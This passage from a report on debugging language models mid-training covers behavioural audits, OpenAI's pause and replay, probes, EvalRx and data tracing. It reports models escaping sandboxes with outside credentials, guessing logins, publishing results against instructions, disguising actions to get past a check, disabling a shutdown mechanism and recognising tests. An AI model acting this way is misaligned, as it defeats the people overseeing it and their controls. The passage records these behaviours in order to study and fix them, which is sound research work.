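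Another 24 people, with no technical background, found about ten times as many failures with the tool as with an improved version of Dynabench's interface. They always used the Dynabench interface first, so practice probably accounts for part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice increased the number of failures found by a factor of at most 2.5.

AdaTest's repairs also worked on other tests. Training on its examples usually fixed the chosen topics, and some others, without breaking any. Training on CheckList's templates often broke other topics, as did training on AdaTest examples from the first round alone, which suggests that repeating the rounds matters. On a harder set of question pairs from another source, AdaTest raised accuracy from 44.4% to 53.8%, while the templates lowered it to 32.9%. Accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell by less than a percentage point with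 either method.

In a case study, a company's team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. They had already tested it with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write extra training data. Two team members found many new failures in an hour, including some they thought they had fixed. One then spent about three hours in the debugging loop. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, rose to about 77, compared with 66 from the team's earlier repairs.

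Once a model has been trained on a set of tests, they are no longer useful for measuring whether it works. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept this because new tests take little effort to make, and the old ones are still a good place to start a search. Old tests alone can miss failures, however. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran their sentiment tests on Google's model, the immigration topic showed no failures. One round of new suggestions found several, such as "I am an immigrant myself", which the model labelled as negative.

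AdaTest works well partly because a person can see at a glance whether the label on a sentence is wrong. An agent can take hundreds of steps, and a person has to read many of them to decide whether anything went wrong.

### Automated behavioural audits

An automated behavioural audit uses other models to search for problems and read the transcripts. For its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, covering attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work. An investigator model, also known as an auditor, acts out each scenario with the target model. It can write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, insert turns that the target never wrote, and rewind the conversation to try something else. With two investigators, the audit produced about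 4,100 sessions for each target.

A judge model reads each transcript and scores it on several dozen scales, such as reckless use of tools or false claims to have finished a task. It applies nearly every scale to every transcript, even when the scale is irrelevant, so the average score depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it accepted unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 did.

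This kind of audit suits a debugging loop because the scenarios stay the same while the investigator adapts to each checkpoint. But two checkpoints never face quite the same conversation, so a matched comparison can only pair results by scenario. The team also needs to keep the same investigator and judge, or rescore old transcripts when it changes the judge. The Mythos 5.1 audit used the older Mythos 5 as the judge. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them, which is a reason to be careful about using a model to judge related models.

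If a scenario looks staged, the target may behave differently from how it would in real work. A team can have another model rate the scenarios for realism, then drop or rewrite the implausible ones. A strict filter could also throw out unusual situations worth testing, so someone should check what it removes. Anthropic makes its settings more realistic by giving the target working tools on isolated computers and, in some sessions, copies of the company's own code. It starts only a few sessions from real internal work, because they can tie the audit too closely to one situation. Anthropic still lists realism among the audit's blind spots, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recognising a test appeared to affect the choices of the newer Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts.

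Other blind spots include very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, and conversations in languages other than English. Anthropic also wanted more scenarios in which the model can't finish the task without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it works. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a November test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Escape was the only solution to most of them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The test provides little evidence about tasks where the way out is harder to recognise.

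### Early checkpoints and the released model

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 throughout post-training. Most of the scores it published are for the final checkpoint, but it also reports some findings from earlier ones.

Fairly early in the RL run for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic staff reading rollouts noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. In a small share of the tasks, the model reached a login screen without credentials and was rewarded for guessing them. Anthropic built a new test from environments without this flaw, and the final model tried to guess credentials in every rollout, as did all the other production Claude models in the comparison. Anthropic removed about half of its computer-use environments from future runs until it could improve them. The early finding came too late, or led to too little change, to remove the habit from Mythos 5.1, so later models will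 benefit instead.

In another case, an outside partner was testing the final checkpoint and one from shortly before it. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the partner's sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Without those records, the behaviour would still have looked new, and the developers might have spent time looking for its cause in the latest round of training.

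Early versions sometimes behave much worse than the released model. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all of the most severe incidents in internal testing predated the final model. That is encouraging, but the number of incidents also depends on how long people used each version and how closely they watched it. Incident rates from running the same test on both versions would be better evidence.

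A checkpoint can also be more capable than the released model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. As Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this version was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. Developers therefore need to say which checkpoint each result comes from, and to repeat on the final weights any tests that matter for the release decision.

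### OpenAI's pause and replay

All these tests depend on someone anticipating the situations in which a model will fail. The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 failed in ways the company had not anticipated. It was a general-purpose model that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it.

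In one case, the model published results outside the company after staff told it to share them only internally. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions belonging to other systems and disguised part of what it was doing to get past an automated check. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time, so they can miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that leads to an unacceptable result. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring the model's internal use.

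During the pause, OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from these failures and tried to make them resemble real use, including how long the model worked. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long rollouts. After OpenAI trained the model to remember them better, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect, and it made the model's actions easier for users to follow. According to OpenAI, improvements on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. Tests built from incidents are only worth having if this is true, but OpenAI gives no figures.

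To check the new monitoring system, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. At least one of these ratings was low partly because of luck. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but it timed out before running.

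OpenAI points out that the model won't necessarily repeat a misaligned action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A few clean replays are therefore weak evidence of a repair. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent replays will all be clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens in one run out of ten, ten replays will all be clean 35% of the time, even if nothing has changed. It takes 29 replays to bring that chance below 5%. More replays won't help if the reconstruction has lost whatever prompted the failure. Running the old checkpoint in the same reconstruction is a good way to check for this. If the old checkpoint no longer fails there, a pass from the new one is very weak evidence that the failure has been fixed.

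The replay also doesn't show how much the retraining achieved by itself, since its purpose was to test the monitoring. A company deciding whether to restore access cares about the combined system, but a team that wants to know whether its training change worked would have to replay the old and new checkpoints under the same safeguards.

OpenAI restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It has since been adjusting them to interrupt users less often, so even the replay results apply to an earlier version of the system. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and it recommends limited, monitored use alongside testing before release.

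### Choosing a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of old tests that a team reruns on each new version to catch failures that have come back. Tests based on real incidents belong in it because those failures have already happened. These tests should stay in the suite after the model passes them, and even after the team has trained the model on them. A pass no longer proves much after that training, but a failure is a clear sign that later training has undone the repair.

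Each repair also needs tests for overcorrection. If the coding assistant has learned to ask before deleting files, the suite should include prompts in which the user has already given clear permission. Otherwise, an assistant that asks about everything would pass every test. AdaTest's immigration example needed the same balance between neutral and negative remarks.

Old attacks can remain useful for a long time. Anthropic developed attacks on browser agents against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on four later models. Without extra safeguards, between 0.28% and 6.04% of attempts succeeded, although some of the successes came from requests that an older model had answered. The 110 environments in this test never appear in training. Anthropic also keeps the prompts, tools and detailed scenario designs that it uses in training out of most of its other alignment evaluations, which helps the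 evaluations stay useful for longer.

A team can run a test less often once every recent checkpoint passes it, which frees hardware for new tests, but it shouldn't drop the test entirely. It should retire tests whose expected answer no longer fits the model's intended behaviour, near-copies of other tests, and replays in which even the old checkpoint no longer fails. A team can also replace a test with a harder one for the same problem, but it should first run both on the same checkpoints. Anthropic did this with Gray Swan's two attackers. If it had simply switched from one to the other, the jump from 0.3% to 19.47% could have looked like a sudden decline in Sonnet 5.

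Old results and tasks need rechecking too. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs "without thinking" had let the models think, because a default setting had changed. A regression suite therefore has to record its settings along with its prompts. Anthropic missed some loopholes in its computer-use tasks because it had checked the tasks with older models that were too weak to find them, and it didn't recheck the older tasks when its methods improved.

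## Explaining a failure by testing rival hypotheses

A stress test can show that a checkpoint deletes files without asking, but several explanations usually fit the same transcripts. A team in the middle of training has to choose among them before it changes anything. The team also has evidence that a linear pipeline often discards, such as saved rollouts and their rewards.

### From a symptom to a test

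In the invented file-deletion example, the team starts by describing the symptom without explaining it. The latest checkpoint deletes a file without asking on 6% of the prompts, up from 4%, and most of the new failures come from long sessions in which the user asked the assistant to "clean up" a folder. "The assistant has become reckless" would already be an explanation, and it could stop people from considering other explanations.

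Next, the team lists causes that would produce this symptom and works out where their predictions differ:

| Possible cause | Cut irrelevant material from the session | Replace "clean up" with "reorganise" | Count the assistant's questions on other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses track of the instruction to ask | Fewer deletions | No change | No change |
| It treats "clean up" as permission | No change | Fewer deletions | No change |
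| RL has taught it not to ask questions | No change | No change | Fewer questions than before RL |

Repeating the instruction to ask just before the end of the session would be a poor test, because it would probably reduce deletions whichever cause is right. It might still be a good repair. The value of a test depends on how differently the rival causes predict its result:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the result if A is true / chance of the result if B is true)

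Suppose the team considers lost instructions (A) and an aversion to questions (B) equally likely. It estimates an 80% chance under A, and 10% under B, that shortening the session would at least halve the deletions. If the deletions do fall that much, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of A. If the team instead repeats the instruction, and the chance of the same drop is 90% under A and 75% under B, seeing that drop moves the odds from even to only 1.2 to 1. These probabilities are rough guesses, but writing them down helps the team see which tests are worth running. The team should also allow for a cause that isn't on its list, or for two causes at once.

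Then the team runs the test that can separate the causes with the least compute. Counting questions in saved rollouts needs no new answers from the model, and editing prompts needs a few hundred. Retraining from an earlier checkpoint without the suspected reward takes far more compute, but it is the only one of the three that can show whether that reward taught the model the behaviour. Editing prompts can show what in the input triggers it.

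Before looking at new results, the team writes down the hypothesis, including the prompts it covers, the direction and minimum size of the expected change, and the result that would count against it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong, and they argue that debugging depends on such claims. The test needs new prompts because the hypotheses came from the long "clean up" sessions, and finding the same pattern in those sessions again proves nothing. The team should also run the test on the checkpoint that failed, because a newer checkpoint may behave differently for unrelated reasons.

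### Editing the prompt

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Rajamanoharan and Nanda edited a prompt to test why models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. The worrying explanation was self-preservation, but the models could also have been confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. When the investigators made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared, as the confusion hypothesis predicts.

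The edit doesn't entirely rule out self-preservation, because an obedient model with some tendency towards it might also have complied. *Why did my model do that* reports the same difficulty in investigating models that cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed. Careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but it's hard to know everything such a change alters. The investigators got their first hypotheses from the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Model Incrimination* turns this approach into a two-step procedure and tries it in six environments. The chain of thought isn't always a faithful account of what drives the model, so the procedure uses it only to suggest causes.

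During training, early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the whole prompt was in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native speaker of English, on flimsy evidence. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, which was an obvious possible cause. When the investigators changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word wasn't necessary. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model started writing in it.

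This led Anthropic to look for a cause in the training data, where it found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Such pairs would teach a model to do what Opus 4.6 did, so they are a convincing explanation. Retraining without them would test that explanation directly. The tool's descriptions can't serve as proof because they sometimes contain made-up details, such as a particular king when the text only refers to his dynasty.

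Developers can automate prompt edits. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a pipeline that collects 30 responses to each prompt and uses one model to look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and collecting new responses, and a judge model scores how well the results support the agent's explanation. One explanation was that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

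With 30 responses on each side, a behaviour that occurs half the time has to shift by about 25 percentage points before the change is clearly more than luck, so the method suits strong effects. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured results of the edits but don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

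### OpenAI's goblins

The fullest public account of tracing an odd habit back to a reward is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, with no drop in test scores or jump in training metrics. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

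GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins much more often, so OpenAI investigated again. One possible explanation was that the models were copying an internet trend, in which case the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. OpenAI split the responses by personality setting and found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality that added instructions telling the model to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

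These shares also give the relative rates. If ChatGPT gives R responses containing M mentions in total, then the mentions per response are:

Nerdy: 0.667M / 0.025R ≈ 26.7 × M/R

all other settings: 0.333M / 0.975R ≈ 0.342 × M/R

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy setting as elsewhere. A general fashion for goblins wouldn't be so concentrated in one setting. But this difference doesn't show that training was responsible, because the playful instructions could produce goblins by themselves, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. Neither explanation easily accounts for the increase from one model to the next.

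OpenAI suspected that RL was amplifying the habit. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it took outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared their rewards with those of outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were or how often a creature output scored higher in an individual comparison. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the creature outputs about 1.3% of the time if it was 16 of 21 datasets, and practically never if it was 160 of 210.

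Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between tasks, but outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward might have favored the playfulness rather than the word itself. One way to test this would be to replace "goblin" with a plain word in each output and score it again. RL would reinforce the word in either case, as long as it tended to appear in high-scoring answers. The distinction matters more for the fix, because a model that has learned general whimsy can switch to another creature when "goblin" is forbidden. OpenAI later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics, though most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

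The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training with and without the instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 2% to 6% of responses with the instructions and from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. The parallel rise shows that the habit was not confined to the Nerdy setting. OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This seems likely, but another reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also produce parallel rises. Training two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would separate these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

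*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares several theories of why training one trait changes others, which could help explain how the habit would transfer. According to one, the model learns the simplest feature that fits the data, such as a word or a tone. Others hold that a trait spreads to traits with the same underlying cause, or to those that lie in a similar direction in the model's activations. In the study, language models used each theory to forecast the effects of fine-tuning without seeing the observed results. In OpenAI's case, one could check whether other features of the Nerdy style had spread along with the mentions of goblins. If only the mentions of creatures had spread, that would suggest the model had learned to use certain words more than it had learned a personality.

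OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. RL rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, so the model mentions goblins more often in its rollouts. Developers then use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". This confirms that the habit could pass to GPT-5.5 through that data, but doesn't show how much of it did.

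Production data help to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 fell. This fall is weak evidence about the reward, because the shares above already imply a drop of about two-thirds if the Nerdy users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because its habit of mentioning goblins did not depend on the instructions. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison.

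GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The company had seen the first rise in November but did not connect it to the Nerdy personality until after GPT-5.4. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. Comparing the rewards needed only saved outputs and their scores, so the delay came mostly from nobody having a reason to look. Routinely comparing word frequencies between checkpoints, without choosing the words in advance, might have provided a reason earlier, though it would also have produced many false alarms.

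### What a probe adds

Two models can give the same wrong answer because one never encoded the relevant information and the other encoded it but failed to use it. These cases are hard to distinguish with behavioural tests, but a probe can help. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the recall of pairings at the end of pre-training, a probe on one Pythia model identified the right pairing in 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six pairings in the prompt. More training on reading the list is therefore unlikely to fix most of these errors.

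When a model answers wrongly but a probe finds the correct answer in its internal state, the model's final scores may still contain that information, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model lost it on the way to its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that scores two options and chooses the one with the higher score. It always gives the first option 0, and it gives the second −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model therefore always chooses the first option, even though the second score shows exactly which option is right. A probe can be correct on every one of this model's errors while the final scores still contain the information. When Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a real model at its last checkpoint, they found no clear advantage for reading the internal state over reading the scores.

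Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than only reading them with a probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the answer that the probe had read. At the final checkpoint, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. So the model's answer can depend on activity in this direction, though the unmodified model may reach its answers in another way. Lee and colleagues warn that interventions on internal features often affect several behaviours at once and work on some inputs but not on similar ones. Sometimes several features seem to control the same behaviour, and there is no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

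The rival hypothesis that the probe is only reacting to certain words also needs testing. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier given only the text. One test set pairs harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Both detectors were scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's on this set, but on a second set the margin was as low as 0.03 for one model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

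Even a good reading of the activations may not explain the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent predicted no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including the kind that Anthropic used on the Russian answers, than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, and Karvonen and colleagues think the tools may do better on complicated ones. For now they advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. Researchers can still use the tools to generate hypotheses, then test them by editing the prompt.

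### Rechecking a probe as the model changes

A team can often repair a probe that stops working after further training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small experimental models became almost no better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, and a simple mapping from the new activations back to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting the mapping required no labelled examples, only the same texts run through both versions of the model.

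Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on two larger models after various updates. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, 57% of cases had a large drop when the probe detected private information, compared with 8% when it detected requests that a model should refuse. The same kind of mapping repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it.

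Tsatsos's results look much more reassuring. Probes from four base models lost almost no accuracy on later versions, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°. A probe can stay accurate after a turn of this size. If nothing else changes, it keeps a fraction of the separation between the two groups equal to the cosine of the angle. At 30° that fraction is 0.87, which is plenty when the groups are far apart. The results also conflict less with Duan's than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on the same set of prompts that Duan used for the refusal probes, which were hardly affected. A team can't assume that a probe for something else will stay as accurate.

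When the team rechecks a probe on a new checkpoint, it can also fit a new probe there and compare the two. If only the old probe fails, the representation has probably moved, and the team can realign or replace the probe. If both fail, the model may have stopped representing the information, or may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Verma recommends measuring every 25 to 50 RL steps how far a model's general behaviour has drifted from its base, and measuring at every checkpoint how its internal representations have moved. A large movement is a good reason to recheck the probes straight away.

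### EvalRx

People who search through many failures will find patterns by luck, and AI agents can do this much faster. EvalRx, an open-source system that Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, introduced in October 2026, tries to prevent this by having agents commit to a test before they run it. It works in five stages:

1. It runs the model on labelled cases and measures possible warning signs for each one, such as repetitive output or a different answer when the wording of the question changes.
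2. It looks for signs that go with failure, and corrects for the number it has tried.
3. It writes one to three hypotheses and freezes them. Each one specifies the suspected mechanism, the cases it covers, the expected direction, the test and smallest effect that count, and the kind of evidence required.
4. It runs the frozen test and marks the hypothesis as supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. It looks for a repair, starting with the least invasive kind, and compares the best candidate with the unchanged model on cases that it has kept aside.

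Repairs range from new prompts, to extra steps or tools around the model, to changes to its activations while it runs, to fine-tuning, which needs a person's approval.

Liu, Jin and colleagues tried EvalRx on four families of models with text, images and audio. The average score rose in all 12 combinations, by between 1.4 and 10.9 percentage points. Scores improved in 30 of the 36 pairings of a model with a task. When a different AI agent ran the text experiments, 12 of 16 pairings improved, compared with 14 for the original agent.

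In one published case study, a small Gemma model often misread charts. EvalRx began with 26 measurements, and one was still linked to failure after the correction, with about a one-in-a-million probability under chance alone. The frozen tests then supported two hypotheses, one about calculation errors. The repair had the model transcribe the chart, then zoom in to refine its reading. Accuracy on the reserved cases rose from 49.2% to 79.7%, with 45 answers fixed and six broken. In another case study, on a word-sorting task, a prompt that required strict copying raised a Nemotron model's accuracy from 12.0% to 25.6%, fixing 22 answers and breaking five. All three hypotheses about that failure passed their tests, so the tests didn't distinguish between them.

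On questions about audio, EvalRx refuted one hypothesis and marked the other two as inconclusive. It still tried a repair based on the inconclusive ones, which was to have the model verify its answer before committing to it. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 60.2%, with 30 answers fixed and eight broken. McNemar's test, described earlier, gives a z-score of 3.6 for this repair and 3.3 for the one on word sorting. The evidence that the audio repair works is therefore at least as strong as the evidence for the word-sorting repair, even though nobody knows why the audio repair works. Liu, Jin and colleagues call it an empirical repair and leave the mechanism open, which is good practice for a debugging team.

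In these experiments, EvalRx tested even the "supported" hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them, which weakens the evidence for them. It used unseen cases only to confirm the repairs. Freezing a hypothesis stops an agent from rewriting it after a bad result, but doesn't make the test independent of the data that suggested it. For the charts, the one-in-a-million result is too strong to blame on luck, so the doubt is about what the link means. In weaker cases, the link itself could also be luck. EvalRx can set aside separate cases for this stage, but in pilot runs there were too few to support many hypotheses.

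Liu, Jin and colleagues also haven't yet compared EvalRx with an agent that has the same budget but searches for repairs without diagnosing the failure. The gains show that EvalRx's repairs can work, but not that its diagnoses helped to find them. None of the three case studies changed the model's weights. If a new prompt fixes a failure, the model already had much of the ability it needed. That is useful to know before changing the training, but it doesn't identify the data or reward that caused the failure.

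### How eight practitioners diagnosed a model

For a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched eight engineers, researchers and data scientists do this work by hand. Each spent about 30 minutes examining a model while thinking aloud. Four had a model that summarised scientific papers and four had one that simplified them. They used a toolkit Beekman had built, with tests, metrics and methods for showing which words had influenced an output.

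Seven of the eight began with a baseline run before trying to explain anything, and five described starting with a small sample to check that the set-up worked. None relied on a single number; they read outputs, compared them with the metrics, and used other methods when the two seemed to disagree. Six wanted to compare runs, such as those before and after a prompt change. These habits are sensible and close to the first steps of the procedure above.

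The participants had more trouble with the later steps. Six needed outside help, such as from a language model, to understand unfamiliar metrics or methods, and definitions didn't help them decide what to do about a bad score. One participant combined several kinds of evidence and concluded that the model "seems like quite the random guesser", which is a testable hypothesis. But none of the eight completed a cycle of forming a hypothesis, changing something and testing again. Another participant wanted to edit the prompt and rerun only the sample that had gone badly. This would have been about the easiest test available, but the toolkit couldn't do it.

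Beekman blames missing features like this one more than a lack of skill, because all eight participants could describe a sensible series of further steps. That may be right, but people don't always do what they say they would, and they had only half an hour with an unfamiliar prototype and no training. Beekman also designed the toolkit, analysed the sessions and found the participants through the supervisors' contacts. The models were already trained, so nobody had to connect a failure to a reward or a dataset.

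All eight liked being able to keep notes, labels and a history of their settings. They had expected to label individual outputs, but the toolkit let them label only whole runs, which is too coarse for recording which failures a hypothesis is supposed to explain.

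## Tracing failures to the training data

A team that suspects its training data has to find out which part is at fault. Knowing that the assistant learned from the data to delete files, for example, isn't enough to decide what to remove. In a linear pipeline, finding the faulty data can only help the next model, but a team that is still training can correct the data before continuing.

### Sorting failures by their likely source

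The team usually starts by grouping the failures, because a single bad answer could have almost any source, while a dozen similar ones narrow the search. Suppose that 17 of the coding assistant's 30 file deletions follow a request to "clean up", eight use the same unusual command, and five have nothing obvious in common. The repeated command suggests that the model is copying it from the training data, so the team can search for it there. The "clean up" group suggests that the training examples treat vague requests as permission to delete files, a pattern that a text search probably won't find. The last five are better left ungrouped.

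Different sources tend to leave different signs:

| Possible source | Typical sign | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong examples | The model repeats a particular error or phrase | Training examples with the same error or phrase |
| Missing examples | The model fails on questions that need the same fact or step | The number of examples that cover it |
| A faulty processing stage | Odd formats or fragments turn up across many topics | The data before and after each stage |
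| A misleading preference label | The behaviour grows during preference training | Differences between preferred and rejected answers |

These signs are only clues. For instance, a faulty processing stage can produce wrong examples, as in Anthropic's case, where English prompts were paired with answers in other languages. Failures that look alike can also have different sources.

To say that a set of examples caused a failure is to make a claim about two training runs:

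effect of the examples = failure rate after training with them − failure rate after training without them

Measuring this for every example in a set of 260,000 would take 260,000 extra training runs, and more to allow for different seeds. In practice, teams therefore narrow the set to a short list of suspects and retrain without those if they have the compute. Even then, the formula can give a misleadingly small answer, because if two sets of examples teach the same habit, removing only one may change very little.

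### Following an odd output back through the pipeline

The developers in *No Second Run* (November 2026) could not afford to retrain for every suspicion. They were building a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch on 11.8 trillion word-pieces, and a full run takes hundreds of thousands of processor-hours. They looked for faults in two shorter pilot runs, which they stopped after 1 trillion and 3 trillion word-pieces. Six pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages between them, had turned web pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets of training data. AI agents did most of the searching, in a loop of eight steps that runs roughly as follows:

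1. Agents read the pilot model's responses to greetings and common questions and pick out anything odd.
2. They sort the odd responses into patterns.
3. They write a detector for each pattern.
4. They run the detectors on all 1,053 subsets.
5. People decide which of the matching subsets to investigate first.
6. Agents trace each subset to its pipeline and inspect the data at every stage until they find where the fault comes in.
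7. They propose a fix, which people approve or send back.
8. The team applies the fix and tests the model again.

One pilot model, given only the word "deepseek", produced what looked like a secret access key for an online service, then repeated the same block of network settings until it reached the length limit. The agents traced this to configuration files that the code pipeline had not cleaned properly. When asked for a dinner recommendation, the model instead wrote a multiple-choice question that began "Does this sentence make sense?" and answered it. A public collection of questions and answers contained many questions of this form, which the filter for synthetic data should have caught. The prompt "New Example" produced an endless series of nearly identical division problems. The developers had used a language model to write some of their training data and had not instructed it to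 vary its output enough.

The faults were in cleaning, filtering and writing the data, and each needed a different repair. Deleting the matching examples would have fixed the existing data, but the third pipeline would have kept producing more like them.

The matches are fairly convincing because a model is unlikely to produce by chance the exact wording of a question that appears throughout one of its datasets. The method should work less well on a habit with no fixed wording, such as overconfidence. A detector may also match subsets unrelated to the failure, so it helps to check how common the pattern is in each subset and how much of that subset the model was trained on. The developers retested the model after the fixes, but their account of the three cases gives no before-and-after failure rates.

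Benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of any single fix either, because the developers changed the data and the training settings together. After 1 trillion tokens, the average over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. *No Second Run* credits these gains to the combined changes.

Some failures that look like data problems start elsewhere. The paper lists five diagnoses that took about a month in total. In one, the pilot models wrote advertisements because advertisements had survived in the web data. In another, after the team resumed a job with its work divided differently among the processors, the program that loads the data no longer followed the original order. A search of the dataset would not have found this fault, since every example could have been perfect. The agents could trace such causes because they had a shared record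 of training metrics, code changes, data changes and causes that earlier investigations had ruled out. The developers say from experience that such diagnoses can take months without this record, which seems plausible, though they didn't run a comparison.

### Following a failed test back to missing knowledge

When a model copies bad text, there is something to search for. A missing fact leaves no text behind. *Programming with Data* (April 2026) deals with this by deriving the training examples and the test questions from the same map of knowledge, so that each question points to the facts the model needed. The method has six steps:

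1. A language model reads textbook-level passages in 16 disciplines and extracts chains of reasoning, 43,953 in all.
2. It breaks each chain into statements that link one step to the next, and collects the concepts in those statements.
3. It writes training examples from the statements and concepts, and test questions from whole chains.
4. Developers train the model and test it. Each failed question carries a label that identifies its chain, statements and concepts.
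5. A judge model classifies the failure as a "concept gap", meaning that the model lacks or confuses a piece of knowledge, or a "reasoning deficit", meaning that it has the pieces but can't combine them.
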